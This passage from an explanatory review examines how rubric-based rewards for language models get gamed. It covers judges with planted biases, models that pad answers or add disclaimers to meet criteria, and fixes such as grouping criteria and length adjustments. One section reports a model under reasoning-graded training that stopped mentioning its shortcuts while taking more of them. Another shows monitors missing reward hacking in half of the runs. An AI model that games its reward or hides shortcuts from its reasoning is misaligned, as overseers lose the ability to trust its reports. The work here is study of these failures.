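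Once hacking had begun, most of the features spread quickly. The three-part format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for such a small model to produce. When the researchers asked the model directly for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%. Raising or lowering the bonus did not change how fast the format spread.

The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. Training on the HealthBench prompts with an unbiased judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The score still rose slightly with the bonus for blessings (to 43.2) or for particular words (to 44.4). Some of the damage did not show up on other tests. The self-praising model trained on VerInstruct did much worse at following instructions but slightly better on Arena-Hard, whose AI judge may reward the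 same habits.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when the hacking began from the training records, without seeing the two parts of the reward. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined each checkpoint separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An answer that ends with a cheerful blessing looks harmless on its own, and the problem becomes obvious only when someone compares early answers with late ones and sees that nearly all the late ones end that way.

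CHERRL's biases are cruder than the mistakes in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, where the judge misread particular criteria. The bonus is large and always rewards the same feature, and the "clean" judge is a language model with its own unknown biases. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which biases a model finds first than of how quickly it would find an ordinary judge's weaker, overlapping biases.

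### Grading the written reasoning

A judge can also go wrong by grading what a model writes about its work instead of the work itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run in which the grader could see this reasoning, so the reward also shaped the reasoning. A model trained this way can look better to the grader by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning the ones it takes.

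During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. This was a small run that was not used in any released model, and it did not test a rubric. But a rubric criterion such as "does not rely on shortcuts" would create the same incentive if the judge relied on the model's own account to decide whether an answer met it.

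## How an answer can meet more criteria and get worse

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a bad answer if the list leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this problem in the medical model they had trained with the strong judge. A panel of three leading models compared the model's answers to 500 prompts from before and after training. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

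### What got better and what got worse

In the comparison without the rubric, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so neither answer gained from coming first.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
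| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and that is the quality closest to what the rubric measured. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from roughly 350 to 950 words.

The overall rating fell further under a weak judge. In the two medicine training runs, it fell by 2.26 under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In the two science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The strong judge therefore prevented more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons with its untrained version.

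### Whether the judges were biased

These results depend on the judges who worked without the rubric, and those judges were not neutral. Their instructions were to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions amounted to a short rubric that was harder on long answers than the medical rubrics were, which probably accounts for some of the 78.4%. Asking the judges only which answer was better would have been a fairer test.

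Without such instructions, AI judges more often err in the other direction. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided. The summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average, and the longer ones may have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated padding from useful content. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for padded answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, each of the study's five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

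Mahmoud and colleagues used newer models from the same three companies, and each one preferred the untrained model's answers on 68% to 73% of prompts. A general dislike of long answers is therefore unlikely to explain the preference, but the instructions may have created such a dislike.

The judges may also have favoured a familiar style, though not their own writing, since both sets of answers came from versions of Qwen. Training may have pushed the model away from ordinary chatbot prose, and judges may mark down text that looks odd. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this, and no doctors compared the two sets of answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) interprets a similar divergence as reward hacking rather than judge bias, but only human readers could settle the question here.

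The closest evidence from human judges is mixed. Experts in Goel and colleagues' study preferred the trained model's research plans overall but found them less clear. However, a word limit had kept that model from adding as much material as the medical model did.

### Why lists favour additions

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from the limits of what a checklist can specify. Its author can list the facts, warnings and formatting that an answer should contain, but it is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead, go off topic or sound too confident. For example, one criterion can require the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, but nobody could list every false statement about pregnancy.

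A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers every medical error, but the judge has to check every claim in the answer instead of looking for one sentence. The criterion is also marked only yes or no, so an answer with ten errors loses no more points than an answer with one.

To measure the imbalance, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the model could not classify the rest.

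| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

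Disclaimers increased most. A model can add "consult a healthcare provider before taking any action" to almost any medical answer without working out what is dangerous about the case. The trained model met far more of the disclaimer criteria, but graders working without the rubric rated it slightly less safe than before training.

Overall, the share of required-content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This fits the researchers' account but doesn't prove it, because the evidence is correlational. The model had more room to improve on required content, so that share might have risen faster even under a balanced rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with more criteria for faults, which would have been a direct test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that how points are added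 up can change the result even when the criteria stay the same.

The trained model did less badly on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics give 76.1% of their weight to required content and 22.5% to avoiding faults. When judges rated the answers without seeing the rubric, its overall rating fell by only 0.24. Leaving out ties, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 407 of 718 prompts, or 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the milder result to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but it is more likely that the ratings fell less because the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8. The rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the model had not trained on them and these judges did not see them.

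### More claims and more errors

Longer answers can contain more errors even if the error rate per claim stays the same. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this by comparing answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Pooling all the prompts would have been misleading, because answers to hard questions meet fewer criteria and contain more errors.

Answers that met more of the criteria for required content tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more claims (0.44). They also tended to make more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). Length was unrelated to how many of the criteria for avoiding faults an answer met.

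If each claim has a probability $p$ of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing an error. Increasing the number of claims to 28, about the same proportional increase as in the length of the medical model's answers, raises that chance to 76%.

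OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same effect in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because each answer contained more claims. Individual claims can also become less accurate, as they did in Rezaei and colleagues' experiment.

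In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. But three sets of answers averaging about 520 characters scored about the same as a group as three sets averaging about 230, with means of 0.875 and 0.868. Covering more criteria, rather than length itself, raised the scores, and a concise writer can cover them in fewer words.

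Rubric training can shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer shrank from 683 tokens (the word pieces that models write in) to 364. The researchers warn that a model can still take shortcuts in a short answer, so checking length alone won't show whether it has learned to game its rubric.

### What happens to work that nobody measures

Economists studied this problem in pay schemes long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

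In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. The worker does some work on every task even without a bonus. If more effort on one task makes effort on the others more burdensome, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. When the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, the best bonus for each unit of effort on the first is

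$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If an extra hour of drilling is worth 10 and takes half an hour from class discussion worth 12 an hour, the best bonus is 10 − 6, or 4. If discussion is worth 20 an hour, the best bonus is zero.

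Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when one task is easy to measure. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, and the contractor finds all kinds of effort equally tiring, any bonus for punctuality does harm. But if work on one task makes the other easier, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, the fraction is negative and the best bonus is larger than $B_1$. A criterion can likewise improve qualities it doesn't mention, for instance if explaining a calculation helps a model get it right.

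The untrained medical model resembled a teacher on a fixed wage, in that its answers were fairly concise and relevant even though no rubric had rewarded it for that. The comparison has limits, because the model didn't get tired and could write longer answers. The scarce resource was partly the reader's attention, and each unnecessary paragraph used some of it.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine that raises a score based on only some of the qualities a person cares about. They assume that the person wants more of every quality, but that limits on what is possible eventually force trade-offs. If the machine raises the score until it can go no higher, every quality the score omits falls to its lowest possible level, because the machine could trade anything above that level for more of a quality the score includes.

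Meeting more criteria can improve an answer at first and then make it worse. Suppose a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the model has 16 sentences for its answer. The rubric lists facts to mention but has no criterion for applying them to her situation. Suppose also that $n$ sentences stating facts are worth $\sqrt{n}$, as are $n$ sentences applying them, so each additional sentence of one kind adds less than the one before.

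| Sentences on listed facts | Sentences on her situation | Rubric score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1.00 | 4.87 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.00 | 5.46 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The rubric score rises with each row of the table. The answer's quality rises until the sentences are evenly divided, then falls, and ends lower than it began. If a rule reserved four sentences for her situation, training would end at a 12 and 4 split, and the answer would still be better than at the start.

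Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove conditions under which rewarding only some of the qualities people care about is certain to do damage, and the damage can be arbitrarily large. Raising any quality must eventually become either impossible or not worth the loss in the others, and at least one unrewarded quality must be able to fall far enough. They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the community's well-being, but reward only two of them. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

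The theorem does not establish how soon this happens. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and a mediocre model can often improve in several ways before gains in one quality require losses in another. This helps explain how training on rubrics can produce real gains but also do harm if it continues too long.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid this in theory. If the machine can't change the unlisted qualities, maximizing a suitable score for the listed ones will improve the whole. Otherwise, someone can keep updating the list to the qualities that matter most at that point, provided the machine wastes nothing and changes things slowly enough. In the ibuprofen example, the second method would mean rewarding sentences about the woman's situation once listed facts made up more than half the answer.

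### Adjusting scores for length

OpenAI now corrects its HealthBench scores for answer length. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI says that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, and that developers could lengthen answers to raise scores without making a model more useful or safer. It acknowledges that some long answers are better because they contain more useful information. To set the correction, it ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness and measured how their scores changed.

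*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a report on a medical model, gives the adjustment as

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c(\ell-2000)$$

where $s$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters, and $c$ depends on the test. On a 100-point scale, each 500 characters beyond 2,000 costs 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer test of help for clinicians. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The cost is only 0.20 points on HealthBench Consensus, the subset on critical behaviours. Models already score about 95 there, so extra length has little left to gain.

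The adjustment can reverse a ranking. These HealthBench results come from the GPT-5.5 report and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
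| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the best unadjusted score and the worst adjusted one, while GPT-6 Astra moves from fifth to first. Adjustment can also change rankings across companies. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional 67.9 to 62.4 before adjustment but trails 57.8 to 59.1 after it.

Other medical tests are also sensitive to answer length. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median detailed answer was three to four times as long as the median concise one, and both models' detailed answers scored higher on the rubric. Each model's knowledge stayed the same, so anyone who compares two models without considering length can mistake a wordy model for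 a better-informed one.

Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge medical model improved from 21.2 to 30.8 on HealthBench while its average answer grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444. Adjusting for length at OpenAI's rate would reduce that gain from 9.6 points to about 1.4. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI set the rate using its own models and an updated version of the test. Still, it is much closer to the ratings from judges without the rubric, who found the trained model's HealthBench answers slightly worse.

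A length adjustment doesn't distinguish useful text from padding, so it deducts as much for a paragraph that warns a patient about a dangerous drug interaction as for an equally long paragraph of platitudes. Padding can still raise the score. If 500 more characters meet a criterion worth 10 points on HealthBench, the answer gains 7 after the deduction, even if nobody needed that information. The adjustment also doesn't detect false or irrelevant claims, and it gives a short answer a bonus for brevity even when that answer leaves out something vital.

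Developers can also aim for the adjusted score. OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in its models' prompts, but the formula is public. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system that combines several AI agents to answer medical questions, reports how the system's HealthBench Professional scores varied with answer length. Answers under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out content the rubrics required, while beyond 5,000 the penalty outweighed the points gained. The developers then told the system how long its answers should be. Average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789 and the score improved, which may mean that clinicians got more useful answers or only that the new length suited the test better.

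## How adding up points lets easy criteria cover for a missed one

The informative answer to the man with chest pain scored 0.75 even though it missed the most important criterion in its rubric. None of the ticks were false, but points from easier criteria made up for the missed one in the weighted sum.

Compensation is often harmless. In the admissions formulas Dawes studied, a strong test score could sensibly make up for weaker grades, because both predicted the same thing. But clear language doesn't make up for failing to call an ambulance. The surgical checklist allows no compensation, since one missed step is enough to delay the operation.

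### Scoring the chest-pain answer again

Three of the five chest-pain criteria concern whether the man needs emergency care. To meet them, an answer must name a heart problem as a possible cause, ask about other symptoms and tell him to seek help. If these three earned their combined 14 points only when an answer met all of them, and the other two still counted separately, the informative answer would keep 6 of its 15 points and its score would drop from 0.75 to 0.30.

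A harsher option is a gate, which sets the whole score to zero if the answer misses an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses one because a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory". Its gate gives no reward to an answer that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The last column below assumes that seeking emergency care is the only essential criterion.

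| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, but no emergency care | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "Call an ambulance now" | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Meets all five criteria | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the gate ranks the ambulance answer above the informative one. Grouping lowers both scores, because the ambulance answer is incomplete too, but it gives much more credit for supplying the missing advice. Adding a sentence about emergency care would raise the informative answer's score by 0.70 with grouping, compared with 0.25 under the weighted sum. But in GRPO training, if every answer being compared misses an essential criterion, the gate scores them all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

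### How ProRubric groups criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a grouping method called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a professional's work, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. The reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{g} W_g \prod_{i\in g} m_i$$

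$W_g$ is the sum of the absolute weights of the criteria in group $g$, and $W$ is the total for all groups. The value $m_i$ is 1 if the answer provides what criterion $i$ requires or avoids what it penalizes, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies these values, a single 0 reduces the group's contribution to 0.

A fragment of a group therefore earns little. If the model meets criterion $i$ in group $g$ with probability $p_i$, and the criteria are independent, raising $p_i$ from 0 to 1 increases the average reward by

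$$\frac{W_g}{W}\prod_{j\in g,\ j\neq i} p_j$$

Suppose a model asks about other symptoms in half of its answers to the man with chest pain and recommends emergency care in a tenth of them. If it starts naming a heart problem every time instead of never, its average reward rises by 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.035. Under the weighted sum, the same change would add 0.25. Once the model reliably names a heart problem and asks about other symptoms, learning to recommend emergency care adds the full 0.7.

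In practice, the language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short description, and the judge gives one yes or no for the whole description instead of multiplying the ticks. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail that group whatever else it contains.

One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria total 233 points, which ProRubric divides into groups for emergency recognition (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Points still add up across groups, so an answer that failed to send this person for urgent care could score 174/233, or 0.75. The groups can also be too strict, because an answer that sends the patient to hospital but doesn't say to avoid food and drink gets nothing for emergency recognition.

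### More criteria met, worse answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with the usual weighted sum, in three separate runs, and tested it on two sets of physician-written criteria from HealthBench. They call the score on the ordinary criteria "coverage" and the score on HealthBench Consensus, the subset on critical behaviours, "appropriateness". The model did not train on the Consensus criteria.

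Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew about fourfold, from roughly 3,000 characters to 11,700.

One user wrote only, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires the answer to convey the right urgency without alarming the parent or burying the emergency referral in text. The other requires it to ask for missing details, such as the baby's age, or to explain what to do in the likely situations. Age matters because a fever is more dangerous in a newborn. The ProRubric model's answer met both criteria in 5,277 characters, about half the length, although that is still a lot for a worried parent to read.

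The size of the drop depends on the judge. These scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did on a separate set of answers (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). It did worse on criteria about complex responses. With Doubao-lite, from the same family as the judge used in training, scores fell by only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores throughout, but they also fell, from 33.7 to 14.4.

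The researchers also asked two of these judges to compare answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, the untrained model's answer won 65.7% of comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 93.6% of those judged by GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers instructed both judges to consider unnecessary length, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one by Mahmoud and colleagues.

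### Testing the reward before training

The incentive to write such answers is visible before training starts. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and recorded how each kind of edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
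| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a model gains about seven points by naming something it hasn't analysed and loses less than one by leaving out its most important advice, so a model that did both would still score several points higher. Harmless rewording also moves the score by about a point, which makes the loss from leaving out that advice barely detectable.

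Grouping removes the reward for naming an item, as the researchers intended. But deleting the key advice lowers the score by only 0.8 points when the criteria are grouped, compared with 2.2 under ProRubric. Based on the formula, this may be because grouping penalizes the deletion only when the answer meets the group's other criteria. If the untrained model's answer already fails the group that contains its key advice, the group scores zero and deleting the advice can't lower it.

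### Which changes helped

To find out whether the arithmetic was responsible, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
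| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the criteria without changing a word recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. The full method recovered 10.8. This difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, in which ProRubric scored from 34.5 to 39.8. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring (36.3), so strictness isn't essential. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

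Making answers 42% shorter barely helped. ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and much more appropriate, so length can't explain the difference between the two methods. Length could still be harmful, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

Changing the criteria's weights did not help either, although it would have worked in the chest-pain example. Tripling the weight of seeking emergency care would give the ambulance answer 17/30 and the informative one 15/30. The researchers likewise tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized needless tests. But critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the lists, so an answer that missed them could probably still earn enough points from the others to compensate.

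Every version trained by reinforcement learning scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The researchers call this a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of what the coverage criteria require. ProRubric gained 8.4 points on coverage and lost 17.3 on appropriateness. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each kind of criterion matters to patients.

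The same model avoided this loss when the researchers trained it to imitate ready-made answers instead. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 35.1. Each answer in the training set had the highest rubric score of six candidates. A rubric can therefore help select good examples even when training directly on its score does harm. However, imitation lowered the model's score on the MedQA exam from 65.2 to 59.5.

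A moderate penalty for moving away from the untrained model also reduced the damage. With it, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, with answers of 4,900 characters. It kept nearly half of its gain in coverage and lost only six points of appropriateness. The same penalty did little for the weighted sum, which scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage. A stronger penalty left both methods close to the untrained model, mostly by preventing them from learning.

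The weighted sum also lowered appropriateness early in training. In a repeat of the experiment, the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, while ProRubric's was still 50.3. By the end, the scores were 23.8 with the weighted sum and 35.3 with ProRubric.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained models on science questions, general dialogue and writing tasks. To compare the four subjects, they used a different measure of appropriateness that applied the same four criteria to each. Under these criteria, an answer should deal with the main request first, suit the user's situation, leave out unhelpful or repeated material, and distinguish what is known from what is uncertain.

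| Subject | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medicine may have suffered most because its rubrics rewarded naming items without analysing them. Doing so earned 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue, and nothing clearly detectable in writing or science. Many science criteria require a calculation or derivation, so a model can't satisfy them by mentioning a term. But relevant, unrequested material earned between 10.8 and 22.7 points in every subject, so even the science model was rewarded for writing too much.

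This doesn't explain the improvement in writing, where unrequested material earned 18.9 points. The researchers suggest that the writing model may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. But when they tested the two placements with similar amounts of material, placement made little difference to the reward. Extra detail may be more welcome in a story than in medical advice. The rubrics also differed by subject. Science averaged 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the others had about 27 to 32 positive ones, so the effect of the subject can't be separated from that of the rubric.

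The claim that trained models answer worse is much less well supported outside medicine. In dialogue, both judges without a rubric preferred the trained model more often than not. In science, one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of the decided pairs, while the other, GPT-5.6-luna, chose it in 90.3%. The trained science model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges disagreed about whether completeness or focus mattered more.

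On ResearchQA, which tests answers to scholarly questions, ProRubric also scored slightly lower than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9). Rewarding added items is less of a problem for such questions, because a user who wants every known method for an experiment benefits from a long list.

### One score for the whole list

Explicit aggregation adds up the points for each criterion, while implicit aggregation gives one score for the whole list. Gunjal and colleagues got their best models with the implicit method and warned that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

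Labels marking the importance of each criterion also made little difference. Training with these labels gave a HealthBench score of 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without them. Like the reweighting experiment, this suggests that better weights alone may not solve the problem.

Researchers at the Korean company NAVER made the clearest comparison of the two methods while building the medical model KMed-31B. They trained a specialist version with each method for 200 steps and tested both versions on HealthBench Professional and HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

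| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

Explicit aggregation did better than implicit aggregation in both unadjusted comparisons and worse in both adjusted ones. The adjustments imply that its answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 8,700 characters, compared with 4,400 for implicit aggregation. By the end of training, answers met 89.6% of the positive criteria in their training rubrics under explicit aggregation and 72.9% under implicit.

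For KMed-31B, NAVER's researchers chose implicit aggregation, in which a judge gives one overall score. They suggest that such a judge stops raising the score once further details no longer improve the answer much. A weighted sum gives full credit for the twentieth criterion just as it does for the first, so the model has a reason to keep writing.

The 28-point difference on HealthBench Hard depends heavily on the length penalty, which subtracts nearly eight points for every 1,000 characters over 2,000. It doesn't show that a doctor would find one set of answers eight times as good as the other. The researchers also trained most versions only once. Still, before the penalty, the model trained with implicit aggregation scored less than six points lower while writing half as much, which many users would probably prefer.

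Implicit aggregation makes the judge's mistakes harder to trace, because a single score leaves no record of which criteria the judge thought were met.

### Criteria that depend on one another

Some criteria make sense only if the answer meets another one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit for using evidence, which should shrink if the facts are wrong. Likewise, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. A weighted sum ignores these links, even if the grader judges every criterion correctly.

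Their method, GEAR, has a language model map the links between criteria before training. It then reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer fails one that it depends on:

$$a_i=s_i\prod_{j}\bigl[1-(1-a_j)(1-r_{ij})\bigr]$$

Here $s_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, and $a_i$ is the adjusted score. The product covers every criterion $j$ that criterion $i$ depends on, and $r_{ij}$ is the share of credit for $i$ that the answer keeps if it fails $j$ completely. The researchers set this share to 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when $i$ doesn't apply without $j$.

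Suppose the advice to avoid exercise depends strongly on the advice to seek emergency care, since telling a man to rest is poor advice if he should be going to hospital. The informative answer would keep only a fifth of the 4 points for exercise, so its total would fall from 15 to 11.8 out of 20, or 0.59. This correction is milder than grouping, but it requires someone to notice the link.

In training, GEAR scored 62.9 on 500 HealthBench conversations, compared with 56.7 for the weighted sum. A strict version, which removed all credit for a criterion if the answer failed one it depended on, scored 54.6. A judge sometimes marks an essential criterion wrongly, and under the strict version one such mistake can remove credit the answer deserved. The choice of links also mattered, since a version that linked criteria at random scored 55.8.

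People comparing answers to the same prompts preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference, but they judged how well the answers appeared to fit the rubric, not whether experts would find them correct. The other scores also come from rubrics, so Lv and colleagues showed that their method makes models better at satisfying linked criteria, but not that their advice improves.

Criteria with equal weights may still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that express their confidence instead of only ticking yes or no. Suppose a judge gives +10 to answers that mention aspirin and −10 to those that don't, but only +2 and −2 for a sympathetic tone, because tone is harder to judge. The first criterion then has five times the influence of the second, although their official weights are the same.

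Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same influence can make a judge's rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct verdicts, the share of answer sets that one judge ranked perfectly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Stretching the scores for a hard-to-judge criterion also magnifies the judge's errors on it. Limiting extreme scores worked better, raising the share to 77.2%. The weights supplied with the rubrics made the rankings less accurate than equal weights did in four of ten comparisons.

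This may be another reason changing the weights did so little in the ProRubric study. If a judge can hardly tell whether an answer meets a critical criterion, tripling that criterion's weight mostly triples the noise. However, Fan and colleagues defined the better answer as the one that meets more criteria. By that standard, the informative answer to the man with chest pain is better than the ambulance answer, so their experiment can't show whether limiting extreme scores prevents compensation.

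### Missing criteria or bad arithmetic

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed the decline in answer quality mainly on rubrics that leave out important ways to fail. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this, saying of its own experiment, "The medical criteria are not to blame." The two explanations are easy to tell apart in simple cases. The chest-pain rubric contains the crucial criterion, so the problem is how the points are added up. The rubric for the woman asking about ibuprofen had no criterion for applying the facts to her situation, and adding up the points differently would not have fixed that.

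A real rubric can leave out a criterion and also let easy points make up for a failed one. When ProRubric grouped the criteria without rewording them, appropriateness rose, which missing criteria alone can't explain. But it also tried adding one criterion to every list, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

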